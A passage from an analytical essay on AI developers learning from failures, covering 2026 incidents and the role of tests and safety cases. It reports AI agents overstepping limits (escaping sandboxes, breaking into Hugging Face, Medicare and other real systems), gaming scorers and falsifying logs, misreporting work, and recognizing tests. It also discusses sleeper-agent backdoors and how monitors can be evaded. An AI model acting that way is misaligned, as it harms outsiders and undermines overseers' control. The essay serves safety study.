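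OpenAI did not know about the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening, so it did nothing to limit it. By the morning of 12 July, many of the agents' runs had ended and the others had found little about the scorer, so activity fell sharply. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was at risk (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Two days later, an alert about unusual activity led OpenAI staff to the agents. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) adds that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and was told that Hugging Face had already done so.

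The harm stayed moderate because the agents were looking for something narrow and ran out of time. Neither limit was a safeguard, and agents with a more harmful aim could have done much more harm with the same access.

OpenAI also found that its training had probably encouraged the behaviour. During a run that contributed to the main model, agents increasingly probed their surroundings for ways to cheat, and some received high rewards for it. The company had already learned from its long-running model that a persistent system will look for ways round an obstacle, and it had been monitoring that model's sessions for several weeks. It also used programs to read the written reasoning of most of its staff's coding agents. But it had not applied what it had learned to the ExploitGym evaluations, which ran without any such monitor.

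OpenAI estimates that its present monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but OpenAI had improved the monitors using what it knew about this attack, so the estimate doesn't test them on an unfamiliar one. An alert also helps only if somebody acts on it, and nobody stopped the evaluation after the alert in June.

### Breaches found in old records

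Anthropic began searching its records two days after OpenAI admitted responsibility. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), staff reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs in which a model could have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organizations. The earliest incidents dated from April.

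Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that provided the test environment. The models mistook real systems for a test and attacked them, which was the reverse of evaluation awareness.

In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 failed to reach the fictional company it was supposed to attack and broke into a real one with the same name. Each time, it recognized from what it found that the target was real and carried on. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software on a public site for programmers. It had reasoned that doing so on the real internet would be wrong, but concluded that its surroundings were staged, partly because the systems' date was in 2026. The software ran on 15 real systems, and Mythos 5 used credentials from one of them, at a security company, to get further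 into that company. An internal research model broke into a third organization and stopped when it realized that the target was real.

Anthropic notes that the newest model behaved best, but warns against concluding much from three cases that were not designed as a comparison. It considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to misalignment. This view is reasonable for the open connection, but less so for Opus 4.7, which continued after recognizing its mistake.

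Nobody at Anthropic knew about the attacks, so no company safeguard cut them short. The public site's security system removed Mythos 5's software after about an hour. Anthropic had reached two of the three organizations by 30 July, and neither had noticed anything. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day the review began, and promised to monitor them more closely.

Breaches occurred in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. If they were independent and equally likely in every run, a trial of 1,000 runs would have had only about a 4 per cent chance of containing one. Four of the six came from a single scenario, so they were not equally likely in every run, but a developer could still have tested its arrangements in a fairly large trial and seen nothing wrong.

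OpenAI found a breach in Australia by searching its old records. On 18 June 2026, or early on 19 June in Canberra, an internal agent was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one government agency, it got into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance system, and retrieved non-public data there. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

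Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes what followed, based on documents tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs. On 10 September it emailed the address that Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, uses for tip-offs from the public. Staff there read the email almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator heard of the breach nine days after the email was sent.

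Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand the facts before contacting anyone, but had learned that it was better to share partial information. He also agreed that the Australians might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. By then the company had confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five Australian government websites.

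### The pauses of August and September

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI restricted access to the weights of the main model involved and suspended reinforcement learning on its newest models intended for release. OpenAI announced on 18 August that the suspension lasted two weeks, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Staff moved to safety and security work, tested the sandboxes by attacking them and extended monitoring. The Stack's *OpenAI took a two-week break from training new models to improve safety* reports that OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold after the two weeks while it carried out smaller ones.

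On 20 September, about a month after that announcement, another OpenAI agent escaped its sandbox during training. The company paused again, this time stopping both the training and the evaluation of its most capable models. A similar failure had happened despite the August work, even though the company was by then looking hard for this kind of failure.

However, OpenAI reacted much faster in September. In the spring, agents that should have been offline had used the internet intermittently for almost eight weeks before the company began stopping the evaluation runs. In September, at most ten days passed between an escape and a general pause. Two events are weak evidence of a trend, but they are consistent with OpenAI having become better at noticing and stopping escapes without yet having learned to prevent them.

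### How long the errors went unnoticed

The intervals below run from the first known error to the first time the developer noticed it.

| Incident | Stage | First known error | Developer noticed | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 misuse | Limited release | From June 2020 | Case by case | No dates for single cases |
| GPT-4o's flattery | General release | 25 April 2025 | By 27 April | 2 days |
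| Long-running model's GitHub submission | Internal evaluation | Before July 2026 | Soon afterwards | No exact figure |
| OpenAI agents' message board | Training | 12 May 2026 | Late May, by one team | About 2 weeks |
| Attack on Hugging Face | Evaluation | 11 July 2026 | 19 July | 8 days |
| Claude models' three breaches | Evaluation | April 2026 | 24 July | 12 to 16 weeks for the earliest |
| Medicare portal | Evaluation | 18 June 2026 | By 12 August | Up to 55 days |
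| September sandbox escape | Training | 20 September 2026 | Before the end of the month | 10 days at most |

The figure for the message board understates how long OpenAI took to respond. One team noticed after about two weeks, but the company as a whole did not act on what that team had seen. Measured to 19 July, when staff began stopping the runs, the interval is 68 days.

OpenAI learned of its error fastest when millions of people were using the product. The errors that went unnoticed longest were in records that nobody was reading, and outsiders found only one of them, the attack on Hugging Face. This supports part of OpenAI's case for release, because users do find faults that staff miss, but only faults that users can see. Users can notice a flattering answer, but a breach of somebody else's computer is likely to go unseen, and may be designed to.

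The table also leaves out errors that nobody has found yet. Suppose a developer's agents caused ten breaches, and the developer found six within a week and never found the other four. Every recorded interval would be under a week, and the developer would seem quick to find its errors.

OpenAI is still searching about 50 petabytes of data for incidents and regards the attack on Hugging Face as the worst it has found so far, according to IANS's *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations of AI agent incidents* (2026). The search costs more than half a million US dollars a day, according to Information Age, and goes back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). The number of known incidents will probably rise as the search continues, even if the agents are behaving better than before.

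### Harm before any release

Four of the incidents in the table affected outsiders while a developer was still testing a model: the GitHub submission, the attack on Hugging Face, the Claude breaches and the Medicare breach. Meta has also disclosed that its models hacked real systems during pre-deployment testing, Axios reports. Requiring developers to be careful about what they release would not have prevented these errors, and OpenAI never intended to release the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face.

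A developer that becomes more careful about release may even add to this risk, because it will run more evaluations to be surer that a model is safe. It usually runs them without the safeguards that protect ordinary users, to find out what the underlying model can do, and this also removes protection for people outside the test. If Anthropic had doubled its 141,006 runs without noticing the open connection, it could have expected about twelve breaching runs instead of six. OpenAI found that agents were more than 100 times less likely to attack its systems during ExploitGym when it gave them the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses.

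To learn safely from errors, developers have to meet the conditions for safe iteration during training and evaluation as well as after release.

### What the errors taught and who paid for them

OpenAI's post of 20 July is the best evidence that iteration can work. The company could pause immediately because only its own staff depended on the model, and it checked its fixes against the original failures before allowing limited use again. Keeping the model switched off would have prevented the GitHub submission, but OpenAI would have known less about long-running models when it built the next one.

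Lessons can also spread between companies, though they often don't. Anthropic looked for breaches only because OpenAI had published its own, and it found them within two days of starting. The railways that Baum and Dahlin studied tended to look at other railways' accidents when their own records were unsatisfactory, but Anthropic had no reason at the time to think its record was bad.

One argument against iterative deployment is that its failures can harm outsiders. Hugging Face, Services Australia and the security company whose credentials Mythos 5 took had not agreed to take part in any test, and several did not know that they had taken part. ChatGPT's users get some benefit in return for putting up with its faults, whereas an agency whose staff have to investigate and secure a breached server gets none.

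OpenAI has now told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company in November and alleged that the attack on Hugging Face was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. No court has tested these allegations. OpenAI denies that it systematically neglects safety and argues that every large developer faces such risks, Inc. Russia reports.

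Containment also failed repeatedly. Agents got back onto the internet on the day OpenAI finished rebuilding the server, and another agent escaped in September after a two-week pause to strengthen the defences. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers do not expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

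OpenAI's handling of its small errors is the weakest point in its record. Its argument depends on people learning what they need to know from small failures before a large one comes. In May and June it had several small failures of the right kind, and its staff saw them but treated each as a local fault. Six weeks after staff saw the first one, hundreds of agents attacked another company. The carrier crews that the Berkeley researchers admired tended instead to take a lapse in one place as a hint of weakness elsewhere.

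OpenAI had the success and the failures in the same summer, so its belief in iteration cannot explain the difference. It had limited the use of the long-running model, monitored it closely and made it easy to stop. In the evaluations it relied on the sandbox and had few other safeguards when the sandbox failed. Iteration worked where OpenAI had created the conditions for it, but the incidents do not show that a developer will always know beforehand where those conditions are needed.

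Even the attack on Hugging Face did little lasting damage, as far as has been reported, and it led at least two companies to change how they work. But one of the investigators wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that it was a major warning and "might be the last one we get". The attack is not enough evidence to tell whether this judgement about the next models is right.

### What case reports leave unknown

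Reports on these incidents cannot show whether iterative deployment made AI safer, because that would require comparing what happened with what would have happened if developers had acted differently. OpenAI wrote in 2022 that deploying its models had taught it far more about safety and misuse than research alone could have. It may be right, but nobody can observe what it would have learned by keeping GPT-3 in the laboratory and spending the same money on research.

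OpenAI made a few narrower comparisons that provide useful evidence about particular safeguards. It replayed old failures with new safeguards, and it tested the same kind of agent with and without ChatGPT's instructions. But it ran few replays, and it notes that a model does not always repeat the same action, so some failures might have disappeared without any new safeguard.

Periods without serious failures are also easy to misread. After OpenAI restored its long-running model with new safeguards, it saw no serious circumvention for several weeks. But if the safeguards had done nothing and serious failures came at random about once every ten weeks, the chance of four weeks without one would still be e^(−0.4), or about 67 per cent. Companies also tend to act just after something unusually bad has happened, when the next few weeks would probably have been better even without a fix.

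The developers wrote most of the accounts themselves, and they have reasons to present their errors as understood and fixed. OpenAI published its report on the attack the same week Alabama's attorney general sent the company a subpoena. Forlini notes that the report leaves out the exact instructions OpenAI gave the agents, which would help outsiders judge why the agents behaved as they did. But the company also disclosed a good deal that embarrassed it, including the alert its staff had dismissed.

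Outsiders could check only part of this. Wijk and colleagues had more than a thousand transcripts and took no payment from OpenAI. But they focused on one week in July, did not assess the company's fixes, and had to let it remove non-public information from their report. They state that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions. A commenter on a copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* on the forum LessWrong thought these terms were far too restrictive and wanted investigators to have the access and independence of the US agency that investigates air crashes.

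Even full access to the records would help only if they were accurate. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had studied how to falsify the logs of their actions, and had succeeded on a small scale in about 7 per cent of the transcripts the researchers evaluated. In the cases they saw, the agents were trying to fool the automatic scorer, not the human investigators, and did not alter their written reasoning. Unlike the wreckage of an aircraft, an AI agent can alter the evidence that people need in order to learn from its errors.

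## Tests and safety cases as substitutes for real failures

Investigators relied on records to reconstruct the attack on Hugging Face, but the agents had learned to falsify some of them. If OpenAI had seen the same behaviour beforehand in a well-contained test, its staff could have studied it without time pressure, and nobody outside the company would have been harmed. Tests do for AI developers roughly what simulators do for carrier crews. Their usefulness depends on how rare the worst failures are and on whether a model behaves the same way in a test as it does in use.

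### Producing failures on purpose

In the simplest pre-deployment evaluations, a model attempts a large set of tasks and a person or program marks the results. In red-teaming, people or other models try to make a system fail. OpenAI's post *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes teams of the company's strongest models that continually try to reach the internet from inside its training systems or to contact agents they should be isolated from. The attackers therefore improve along with the models that have to be contained, although models from the same company may miss the same weaknesses.

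Developers also put models in simulated workplaces. Testers might give a model a fictional firm's files and an assignment it cannot honestly complete, then watch whether it admits this. In August 2026 OpenAI used smaller training runs to see how models behaved and whether its safeguards worked before it began its largest run. Morone and Woodhouse recommended pilot programmes of this kind. A pilot can reveal any fault that does not depend on the size of the run.

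Some researchers go further and train a model to misbehave so they can study whether anyone would notice. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues at Anthropic (2024) trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to add security flaws when it gave 2024. Ordinary safety training did not remove this behavior. When the researchers trained the models on prompts meant to provoke the flaws, the models became better at recognizing the real trigger and so looked safer than they were. The experiment shows that a developer who produced such a model by accident could not count on the usual methods to repair it, though it does not show that ordinary training produces such models.

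In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Sam Marks and his colleagues gave a model a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three teams succeeded. The fourth, which could talk to the model but not see its weights or training data, failed.

In experiments like this, researchers plant the faults themselves, so they know how many there are to find and can calculate what share is found. Nobody can do this with real incidents, because a developer's list of incidents leaves out every error that nobody has found. The weakness is that a planted fault may be easier or harder to find than a natural one, and the four teams knew there was something to look for.

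### What a clean record allows

If a model goes through 1,000 test runs without a failure, the rule applied to the Vinson's landings excludes only a failure rate above about 3 in 1,000. The true rate may be zero, but the test is also consistent with 3,000 failures in a million uses. To lower the limit to one in a million, testers would need about three million runs without a failure.

A single failure in the 1,000 runs would raise the limit only from 0.3 to about 0.47 per cent. The failure would be valuable mainly because staff could look for its cause, which they cannot do when every run succeeds.

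The rule also assumes that the runs are independent. If testers repeat 20 scenarios 50 times each, and failure depends mostly on the scenario, they have closer to 20 independent trials than 1,000. Even if they see no failures, up to about 14 per cent of scenarios could then be dangerous. This concern is realistic, because four of the six breaching runs that Anthropic found came from one scenario. Missed failures also matter, since the upper limit on the failure rate doubles if a grader notices only half of them.

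Testing agents one at a time may miss what many agents do together. Andrea Baronchelli, a professor of complexity science quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, points out that group size can change how interacting agents behave, and that testing each agent alone cannot always predict this. About 1,200 agents exchanged messages before the attack on Hugging Face, and even a thousand tests in which a single agent behaved well would have revealed little about how a group that large would behave.

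Whether 3,000 failures in a million uses would be tolerable depends on what the failures are. A developer can find and correct flattering answers while the system is in use, but if each failure is a break-in at another organization, the test provides almost no useful assurance.

### Why testing cannot show very high reliability

Software engineers met this limit before AI developers did. In the late 1980s, computers began to move the control surfaces of airliners, and aviation authorities expected failures that would destroy the aircraft to occur less than once in a billion flying hours. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), by the software reliability specialists Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, concluded that testing could not show that a program met this standard.

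A billion hours is about 114,000 years, so even a hundred copies of the program running day and night would need more than a thousand years to accumulate them. Littlewood and Strigini also showed how little people can conclude from a shorter test. If testers begin with no opinion about the failure rate and then see t hours without a failure, the chance that the program will run for another s hours without one is t/(t + s). After 10,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 10,000 is one in two, and the chance of another billion is about one in 100,000.

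Testers can reach a more confident answer only if they had good reasons for confidence before the test. Littlewood and Strigini considered possible sources of such reasons, including mathematical proof and the records of earlier products, and did not think any of them were sufficient. Their argument still allows that a program may be very reliable without anybody being able to demonstrate it.

This result applies to a program that stays the same. AI developers change their models every few months, and training can alter any of a model's weights, so engineers cannot identify a part that stayed the same. The old model's record is therefore evidence about the new one only to the extent that the two behave alike.

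Even a small chance that a new model behaves differently can greatly weaken the old model's record as evidence of safety. Suppose the old model has had a million uses without a certain failure, so its failure rate is at most about three in a million. Staff think the new model is very likely the same, but they see a 10 per cent chance that training has raised the rate to one in 2,000. They run 1,000 tests and see no failure. A model with the higher rate would still pass all the tests about 61 per cent of the time, so the chance that the new model has that rate falls only to about 6 per cent. If it does, they can expect about 500 failures in the next million uses.

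The staff in this example had a figure for how likely the change was. In practice, someone has to guess it, and disagreement about the guess is much the same as the disagreement between Yudkowsky and his critics over how much carries over from one system to the next.

### The model that OpenAI withheld

GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a new model can be worse than the one it replaces, and that tests can reveal this before release. OpenAI had planned to release it in ChatGPT and Codex, its programming tool, in October 2026, but dropped the plan on 28 September. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that in some internal tests the model did not accurately disclose what it had done, and that it tended to go beyond the tasks it had permission to perform.

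According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model had also become better at finishing complex tasks and less prone to what OpenAI calls "model laziness", or stopping before the work is done. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, told the *Wall Street Journal* that it is difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles. The long-running model that submitted its contest entry to GitHub was similarly persistent and also exceeded its permitted scope.

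Testing works well for faults of this type because they are fairly common. If a model misreports its work in one run out of 20, testers have a more than 99 per cent chance of seeing this at least once in 100 runs. Comparing two models is also easier than proving one of them safe. If the old model misled testers in 20 of 1,000 runs and the new one in 40, chance alone would seldom produce so large a difference, and testers could tell that the new model was worse without knowing what rate is acceptable.

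OpenAI's decision to give up the release is a good example of anticipation, since the company did not wait for customers to be harmed. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* reports that Altman said on television that the decision was the normal course of business, because the model would not have been good for users. If Altman is right, the case proves little about how OpenAI would treat a model that users loved but that had a rarer, more dangerous fault.

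Outsiders also cannot judge how dangerous the model was because, as Baronchelli noted, the information released did not show how likely it was to cause harm. Fazl Barez of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, whom the Science Media Centre also quoted, welcomed the decision but wanted independent oversight of how companies make such decisions.

OpenAI intends to keep the same base model, look for the root cause and use reinforcement learning to reward the correct behaviour, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. Barez also warned that training a model to do better on the tests where a problem appeared does not necessarily address the underlying issue, and said that developers need evidence that the improvement holds beyond those tests. Wentworth made the same point about training that removes only the errors people notice.

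### Forecasting failures too rare to see

A developer's tests may be too small to include a failure it wants to know about. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) describes a way to learn more from a small test than the number of failures.

Jones and colleagues start from the fact that a model's answers vary. A question that has produced no dangerous answer in 100 attempts may still have a one in 10,000 chance of producing one. Researchers can calculate the chance of a particular answer without waiting for it to appear, even if that chance is one in a hundred million. The model assigns a probability to each piece of text that might come next, and multiplying the probabilities of the pieces in the answer gives the probability of the whole answer. Jones and colleagues call this the query's elicitation probability.

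Most questions have elicitation probabilities close to zero, and the danger comes from the few that do not. Jones and colleagues found that if p is the highest elicitation probability among n questions, −log(−log p) rises almost linearly with log n. Their analysis uses extreme value theory, which statisticians also use to estimate the highest flood in a thousand years from a century of river levels.

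Suppose the worst of 100 questions has a 10⁻⁸ probability of producing the dangerous answer, and the worst of 1,000 has a 10⁻⁶ probability. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 8 to 6, and on the straight-line rule it will shrink by another quarter for every tenfold increase in the number of questions. It would be 4.5 for 10,000 questions, about 3.4 for 100,000 and about 2.5 for a million. The worst of a million questions would produce the dangerous answer about once in 340 attempts. A developer who had tested 1,000 questions and never seen that answer would have learned that a public release was likely to produce it.

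Jones and colleagues checked their forecasts against larger tests. The forecasts predicted when bad behaviour would emerge, including help with dangerous chemical synthesis and attempts to gain power, in tests with up to 1,000 times as many queries as the researchers had used to make the forecasts. Their method improves on the 3/n rule because it uses information about how close the model came to failing. Near misses in ordinary life are hard to interpret because nobody knows how close they were to disaster, but here researchers can calculate how close the model came.

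The forecasts still depend on the test questions resembling those that people will ask. A user who deliberately looks for a weakness will reach the worst questions sooner than one who asks at random. Researchers also have to decide which behaviour to look for, so the method would not have warned Wentworth's imaginary inventor about the garage generator. They would also have to repeat the work for every new model.

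### Models that recognize a test

All these calculations assume that a model behaves the same way in tests as it does elsewhere. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, examined this assumption in September 2025. They were trying to train two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, not to take covert actions, such as deliberately withholding relevant information from a user. The models learned to read a set of rules against deception and reason about them before acting.

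In a range of test situations unlike those used in training, o3's rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent, and o4-mini's fell from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent. But the models often wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being evaluated. When the researchers altered the reasoning to make a model more aware of the test, it took fewer covert actions, and when they made it less aware, it took more. They therefore could not rule out that part of the improvement came from the models learning to recognize tests.

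Clean test results can be much weaker evidence if a model recognizes tests. Suppose a model misbehaves only when it fails to recognize a test, and it recognizes nine tests out of ten. Only 100 of 1,000 clean runs then provide any information, and the upper limit on its failure rate in use rises from 0.3 to 3 per cent. If it recognizes 99 tests in 100, only 10 runs provide information and the limit is about 26 per cent. The developer does not know how often the model recognizes tests, because a model may recognize a test without saying so in its output.

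A model's belief that it is being tested can also make it more dangerous, as it did when Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software. The same model might behave better than usual when it suspects that testers are checking its honesty and worse when it thinks that a simulated target cannot suffer, so a developer cannot correct test results by a fixed factor.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines call for developers to track whether models recognize tests, and to set thresholds beyond which work cannot go ahead. The company also wants to keep the programs that score a model in training from seeing its written reasoning. If these graders punished a model for writing that it was in a test, it would learn to leave this out, and the developer would lose its best sign that the model recognizes tests.

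A threshold on recognition is sensible, but the easiest way to meet it is to have models that say less about what they notice. OpenAI tries to measure this separately by checking how reliably a monitor can detect misbehaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. A model that writes down its intention to cheat is easier to monitor than one that doesn't.

More realistic tests would help, and developers can make them from records of real work, as OpenAI did by replaying its long-running model's failures. These tests are realistic because the failures happened, so someone first had to suffer from the original errors, or at least notice them.

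### Arguments that a system is safe enough

If no single test can establish that a model is safe, a developer can at least write a safety case, which sets out all its reasons for thinking the model is safe so that others can challenge them. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces safety cases to safety-critical industries. In Britain, the best-known reason for requiring them was the 1988 explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform, which killed 167 people. A public inquiry into the disaster recommended that every operator should have to submit a safety case to the regulator.

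In a safety case, the operator has the burden of explaining why the system is safe, and a gap in the explanation is a reason to wait. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers should be able to give such an explanation both for developing a system, including training it, and for deploying it.

OpenAI adopted the idea of safety cases after the summer's incidents. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which it published on the day it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, proposes requiring developers to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because each new level of ability brings complexity nobody has dealt with before.

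Under the guidelines, staff should review the training data and repair tasks that reward cheating, isolate the models and try to break the isolation themselves to find its weak points, and monitor agents' behaviour during training. OpenAI also wants to store agents' transcripts where nobody can alter them, which would prevent the kind of loss that occurred when security staff wiped the agents' message board.

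The rules about people resemble some habits of high-reliability organizations. According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report on the guidelines, a member of another team must look for holes in the safety case, estimate the risk separately, and write a dissent that the training team must answer. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and each of them can veto the run. The leader responsible for the run is accountable for the safety case and any incident, and this counts in performance reviews.

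Under the guidelines, a training run pauses automatically if staff do not acknowledge a priority alert within a set time. This rule helps when alerts go unanswered, but it would not by itself have stopped the evaluation that ended at Hugging Face, because the staff on call investigated the 27 June alert and decided that the work could continue. The guidelines also apply only to reinforcement learning, as The Indian Express notes, and the attack took place during an evaluation.

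After a serious incident, OpenAI expects its researchers to look for the cause by experiment, for example by changing one part of the training and checking whether the behaviour still appears. It also promises to tell affected outsiders as soon as possible and to publish its findings. AI developers who run such experiments have an advantage over aircraft investigators, who can rarely repeat a crash with one thing changed.

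thezvi thought the list would put the industry miles ahead of where it was, but doubted that completing all of it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. One worry was that the approach depends on enumerating risks, which leaves out any that nobody has thought of. Another concerned near misses. An agent that tries to get round its safeguards and fails should, on this view, count as a misalignment incident from the moment of the attempt. Otherwise a strong barrier would hide the very evidence that its builders need, since they would record only the attempts that succeeded.

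### Reviews between stages

By 18 November OpenAI had extended the approach from training to the rest of a model's life cycle. It now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal deployment, and another before external deployment. At each review, staff evaluate whether the model and its safeguards are together sufficient, given what the model can do and access.

The company relies on different protections at different stages. During research it assumes that it cannot yet fully trust a model's alignment, so it depends mostly on isolation and monitoring, and it thinks frontier training should have no live internet access. Employees and customers who use a model for practical work have to give it access to files and services, so isolation protects less and the company has to rely more on the model's own behaviour. OpenAI also says it now monitors all internal deployments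 in which models use tools.

This order is sensible because it requires trust only at the last step. It resembles an aircraft carrier's training before deployment. It also lets the developer withdraw at two points before the public is involved.

However, a review between stages can use only evidence from the previous stage, and a model's situation changes at each stage. A model may behave well in a sealed sandbox only because it has no way to do otherwise. If 1,000 agents in a sandbox never send customer data to an outsider, the reason may be that the sandbox contains no customer data and no outsiders. The company learns how the agents treat such data only when it gives them some, and by then an error can do harm.

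The company still decides whether a model advances, as it does under the Preparedness Framework. Adding reviewers also helps less than it seems to if they all read the same document. If three reviewers each have an even chance of noticing a flaw and look independently, at least one will notice it seven times in eight. But if the flaw is a fact that the document omits, all three may miss it.

### The outside assessors

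Outsiders could supply some of the missing independence. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR and two younger organizations, Transluce and Goodfire. Staff from all four will work within the company. The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* include disclosure of conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods for the assessors.

Each organization has a limited task. Transluce will spend six weeks examining the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that existing monitors may have missed. Goodfire, which analyses the inner workings of models, will help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training. thezvi remarks that this makes Goodfire more a contractor than an inspector.

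Apollo has the task closest to testing a safety case. A team of six will work at OpenAI for four months and assess four claims. The claims are that OpenAI's training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions, that strong tests do not bring out subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect a model reasoning about it.

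In September, Altman had pledged to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as an employee, and critics think OpenAI has not kept the promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages (HeadTopics, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, a repost of an NPR report). If an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for such assessments exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

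The restriction on conversation matters because staff may tell assessors things that the official evidence leaves out. At OpenAI in the spring, one team had seen an agent on the message board and others had not. An assessor who read only the official evidence would not have learned of it, but one who ate lunch with that team might have. Mikita Balesni, a former safety researcher at the company, recalled that during his last week he heard assessors negotiating for small improvements in access and asked colleagues why, given Altman's promise, the negotiation was happening at all.

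Apollo and Transluce are also limited in what they can publish. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can say how the removals affect what readers can judge. Transluce cannot publish its results on models that OpenAI uses only internally, and those models did most of the known damage.

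thezvi points out a larger omission, which is that none of the four organizations will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. A safety case may be sound on paper and fail because staff did not do what it describes. Outsiders have a similar difficulty with OpenAI's proposal that every developer should prove its safeguards before crossing a threshold. The company's published perplexity scores come from its own internal code, and third parties cannot verify them, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

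Miles Brundage, who had accused OpenAI of rewriting the history of GPT-2, had already worked with several dozen others on what a fuller audit would need. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which corresponds to the best current practice, auditors depend heavily on what the company provides. At the highest, they could rule out serious deception by the company, but Brundage and colleagues think the two upper levels are not yet feasible. They also want auditors to look at the whole organization, since a model can cause harm even if the company never releases it.

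### Anticipation or summary

Wildavsky's distinction between anticipation and resilience suggests asking whether a safety case predicts how a system could fail and shows why it will not, or collects evidence that the system has not failed so far. Both kinds of safety case can have the same format and lead to the same conclusion.

The second kind can be dangerous because it looks like the first. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people aboard died. The aircraft had a recent safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found in 2009 that the people who drew it up had treated the work as paperwork. Despite the hazard in front of them, they had assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years.

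The containment parts of OpenAI's safety cases can anticipate failures. Engineers can assume that a model will try to escape, work out what it could reach, and cut off that access, all without knowing the model's goals. Red-teaming adds evidence about whether the barrier holds. The argument for containment can still be wrong, as OpenAI's judgement of its sandbox was, but someone can examine it and find the mistake before a failure.

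The parts that concern a model's motives mostly summarize past trials. As 卜 describes the guidelines, the monitors should catch known types of misbehaviour, meaning those that have already happened or that someone has managed to provoke. Of the four claims that Apollo will assess, only the one about detecting a model's reasoning concerns what would happen in a case that has not yet occurred. The other three concern how the company trained its models and how the models have behaved in tests and at work. Finding no problems there would not rule out a new kind of failure.

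Developers can combine sandboxes with monitors, and the protection this gives depends on whether the two fail independently. Suppose agents escape the sandbox in one run out of 1,000 and monitors miss one escape in 20. In 100,000 runs, agents would escape about 100 times, and about five escapes would go unnoticed. But the persistence that leads an agent to find a hole in the sandbox may also lead it to avoid the monitor. If monitors missed half of the escapes for this reason, about 50 would go unnoticed, and testing each layer by itself would not have revealed the problem.

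OpenAI's required dissent is the most promising part of its procedure, because its author has to imagine a failure instead of reporting that none has occurred. Nobody working on Nimrod's safety case had both that job and the standing to do it. The dissent's usefulness will depend on how much its author knows compared with the training team, and on whether good objections sometimes stop a run. OpenAI could publish how often objections stop runs without revealing technical secrets.

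A safety case also has to expire. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks, because companies keep changing their models and software. They propose that every finding should state the assumptions it rests on and lapse when one of them fails. OpenAI's guidelines come close to this by requiring staff to be ready to pause all affected runs as soon as someone discovers a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security hole. This rule would have applied in May, when an agent first reached the internet from a system everyone believed was closed, but only if the team that saw it had known which safety case depended on that belief.
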